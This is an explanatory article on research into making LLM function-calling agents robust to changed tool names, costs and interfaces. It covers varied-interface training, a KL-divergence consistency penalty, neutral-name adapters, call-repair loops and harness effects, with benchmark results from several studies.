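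Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. They used an existing training recipe but replaced its roughly 4,000 normal examples with examples altered in one of 16 ways, all from the first three groups. Each accuracy below is the score on unchanged tasks minus the reported loss.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Varied interfaces |
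|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Available tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Names, costs and response times | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| First call fails | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Varied training helped most with misleading names and costs, and it did not reduce performance on unchanged tasks. It made no difference when the list contained extra tools.

The last row surprised Zhou and colleagues, because failed calls never appeared in training. They suggest that the agent had become more persistent. It gave up without a second call in about 240 trials, down from 380, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462. But ordinary reinforcement learning had made the original model worse at recovering from a failed call. Much of the apparent gain from varied interfaces comes from avoiding that harm, and the improvement over the original model is only about 4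 points.

The agent had practised on the same kind of misleading names that appeared in the test. In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only the first two groups, and its accuracy on the third rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. With a training set of the same size that included the third group, accuracy reached 30.3%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on practice with the same kind of change, as it did for robots tested on physics outside their training range.

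### Comparing the agent's choices across interfaces

Varied training rewards a correct call under each interface separately. An agent could satisfy it with a different shortcut for every variant it meets, such as a familiar name in one and a position in the list in another. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, therefore add a direct comparison between interfaces, which they call cross-interface policy regularisation. It works as follows:

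1. Software replaces every tool and argument name with a neutral one, so that forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The descriptions and data types stay the same.
2. It builds a second version of the tool list. Each tool gains an inferior twin, for instance one whose description calls it slower or outdated. All the tools then receive new neutral names and a new order. The software keeps a record of which tools in the two lists are equivalent.
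3. Whenever the model is about to make a call, the software reads off the probability of each tool and of answering without a tool.
4. The training adds a penalty if equivalent choices have different probabilities under the two lists.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(a) · log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

where q(a) is the probability of choice a under the first list and p(a) its probability under the second. The first list serves as a fixed reference, so the training moves p towards q. Suppose the model gives the forecast tool 90% and no call 10% under the first list. If these become 60% and 40% after renaming, the penalty is about 0.31. If the missing 30% goes to the inferior twin instead, the penalty is about 7.7. The twin does not exist in the first list, so its reference probability is zero, which the software replaces with a tiny number (10⁻¹² in this example) to keep the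 result finite.

The method makes this comparison in two ways. The first changes only the tool names in a response the model has already written and recalculates the probabilities. The second has the model write four new responses for each list and compares the averages, because a list with inferior twins may require different reasoning. The method also keeps the ordinary reward for correct calls, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the same wrong tool under both lists.

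After training, an adapter still gives the model neutral tool names and replaces them with the real names in the model's calls. This resembles the formula that converts a robot's commands for a new stiffness, except that translating a name is exact and doesn't depend on timing.

### How much the penalty adds

The main test used 2,501 function-calling tasks with 13 kinds of change that were absent from training. In the cost and speed tests, a worse tool kept the familiar name and the better one got a new name. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

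| Training | Names in the test | Unchanged tools | Typing errors and lookalike tools | Cost and speed, preference stated | Cost and speed, no preference stated | Mean of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Standard | neutral | 70.7% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 33.5% | 49.5% |
| Varied interfaces | neutral | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% | 54.2% |
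| Varied interfaces and penalty | neutral | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% | 56.1% |

The full method raises the mean from 40.6% to 56.1%. Hiding the names from the standard model accounts for 8.9 points of this gain, varied training for another 4.7, and the penalty for only 1.9. Tajdini and colleagues trained each configuration once, and their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test tasks, so a second training run could change the 1.9 points considerably.

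The inferior twins matter more than the penalty. Without them, accuracy in the tests with a stated preference fell from 53.6% to 48.1%. When the researchers added only one tool and did not reorder the tools, the model learned to choose by position, scoring 70.8% when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the costlier one did.

The column with no stated preference also needs careful interpretation. The user asks the agent to describe the tools before acting but does not ask for a cheap or fast one, yet the test counts only the better tool as correct. Choosing the cheaper of two equivalent tools is sensible, but an agent that chooses the other has not disobeyed the user.

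On a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the means were 76.4% after standard training with the original names, 79.7% with varied interfaces and 80.7% with the penalty. Results for the penalty were less favourable on two other benchmarks. On RoTBench, which corrupts tool and parameter names, the model scored 39.7% on the corrupted lists with the penalty and 49.0% without it, both with neutral names. On τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer over several turns, standard training with the original names beat the penalty method in every condition, though with wide margins of error. Tajdini and colleagues point out that the penalty method's score fell least on τ²-bench when the tools changed. However, it also started lower, which makes the small drop less impressive.

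They also returned to WebShop, where AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when synonyms replaced the two action names. They trained a copy of the model, with the penalty added, to act under neutral names the same way the released model acts under the original names. The copy scored 81.0 with the adapter and 76.0 when it saw the synonyms directly.

The released model scored 75.7 with the adapter and no extra training. The same model had scored 2.4 with PIPE's symbols, although the adapter's neutral names were just as meaningless. The two projects evidently presented the renamed actions differently, and Tajdini and colleagues don't explain which difference mattered. A score after renaming can therefore depend on how the experimenter rewrites the prompt.

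When the researchers swapped the two names, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched, both versions scored zero. The extra training had taught the agent to handle unfamiliar names, but not familiar names whose meanings had changed. The adapter avoids the problem by hiding the names, so it must stay in place after training. The largest model in the study has 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a much larger model would need the adapter.

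### Repairing calls without retraining

Tools also change gradually after an agent's deployment, as developers rename fields, rewrite descriptions and add new tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested these changes separately on Qwen3.5-9B, using 300 tasks based on conversations. Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and renamed parameters lowered it by 0.7. Adding one distracting tool lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes combined.

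This seems to contradict the collapse in WebShop, but the tests differ. The researchers renamed only the tool's parameters, not the tool itself. Each task also started with only one tool, so the agent could not choose the wrong one until they added the distractor. The model also had not been fine-tuned on recordings that used the old names.

Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program checks each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If the check fails, the model is shown the errors and gets one chance to correct the call. If the call named no tool, the model first chooses one from the list of available tools. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, with heavier changes, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate set of runs, just asking the model again raised accuracy from 59.0% to 61.0%, so most of the improvement came from the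 error messages.

Part of the improvement, 12 of the 45 corrected tasks, came from fixing mistakes unrelated to the changes. How well the repair works also depends on the model. With Llama-4-Scout, which often left out the tool name, the repair recovered only 1 of the 11 tasks that the changes had caused to fail. With GPT-4o-mini, there was little to recover, since the changes lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

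This kind of check can catch an outdated name but not a bad choice of tool. For example, if an agent calls the expensive tool whose name ends in "Budget", the call is valid and the program allows it.

### When the harness changes

A language model's harness is the surrounding software that assembles the prompt, runs the tools and decides how much of the earlier work the model can still see. PIPE's translator, the neutral-name adapter and the repair program are all part of the harness. In a separate comparison on the 200 tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that changing the layout of the tool list to a compact standard format raised accuracy under changed interfaces from 64.0% to 81.0% before any repair.

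Renaming an action leaves the agent's information and abilities unchanged, but changing the harness can alter more than names. A harness also controls what information reaches the model, such as error messages from the repair program or the record of earlier steps in a long task. Changing that information is more like changing the length of a walking robot's memory than relabelling its motors. A model that understands every tool description could still do worse if the harness dropped an observation it needed later.
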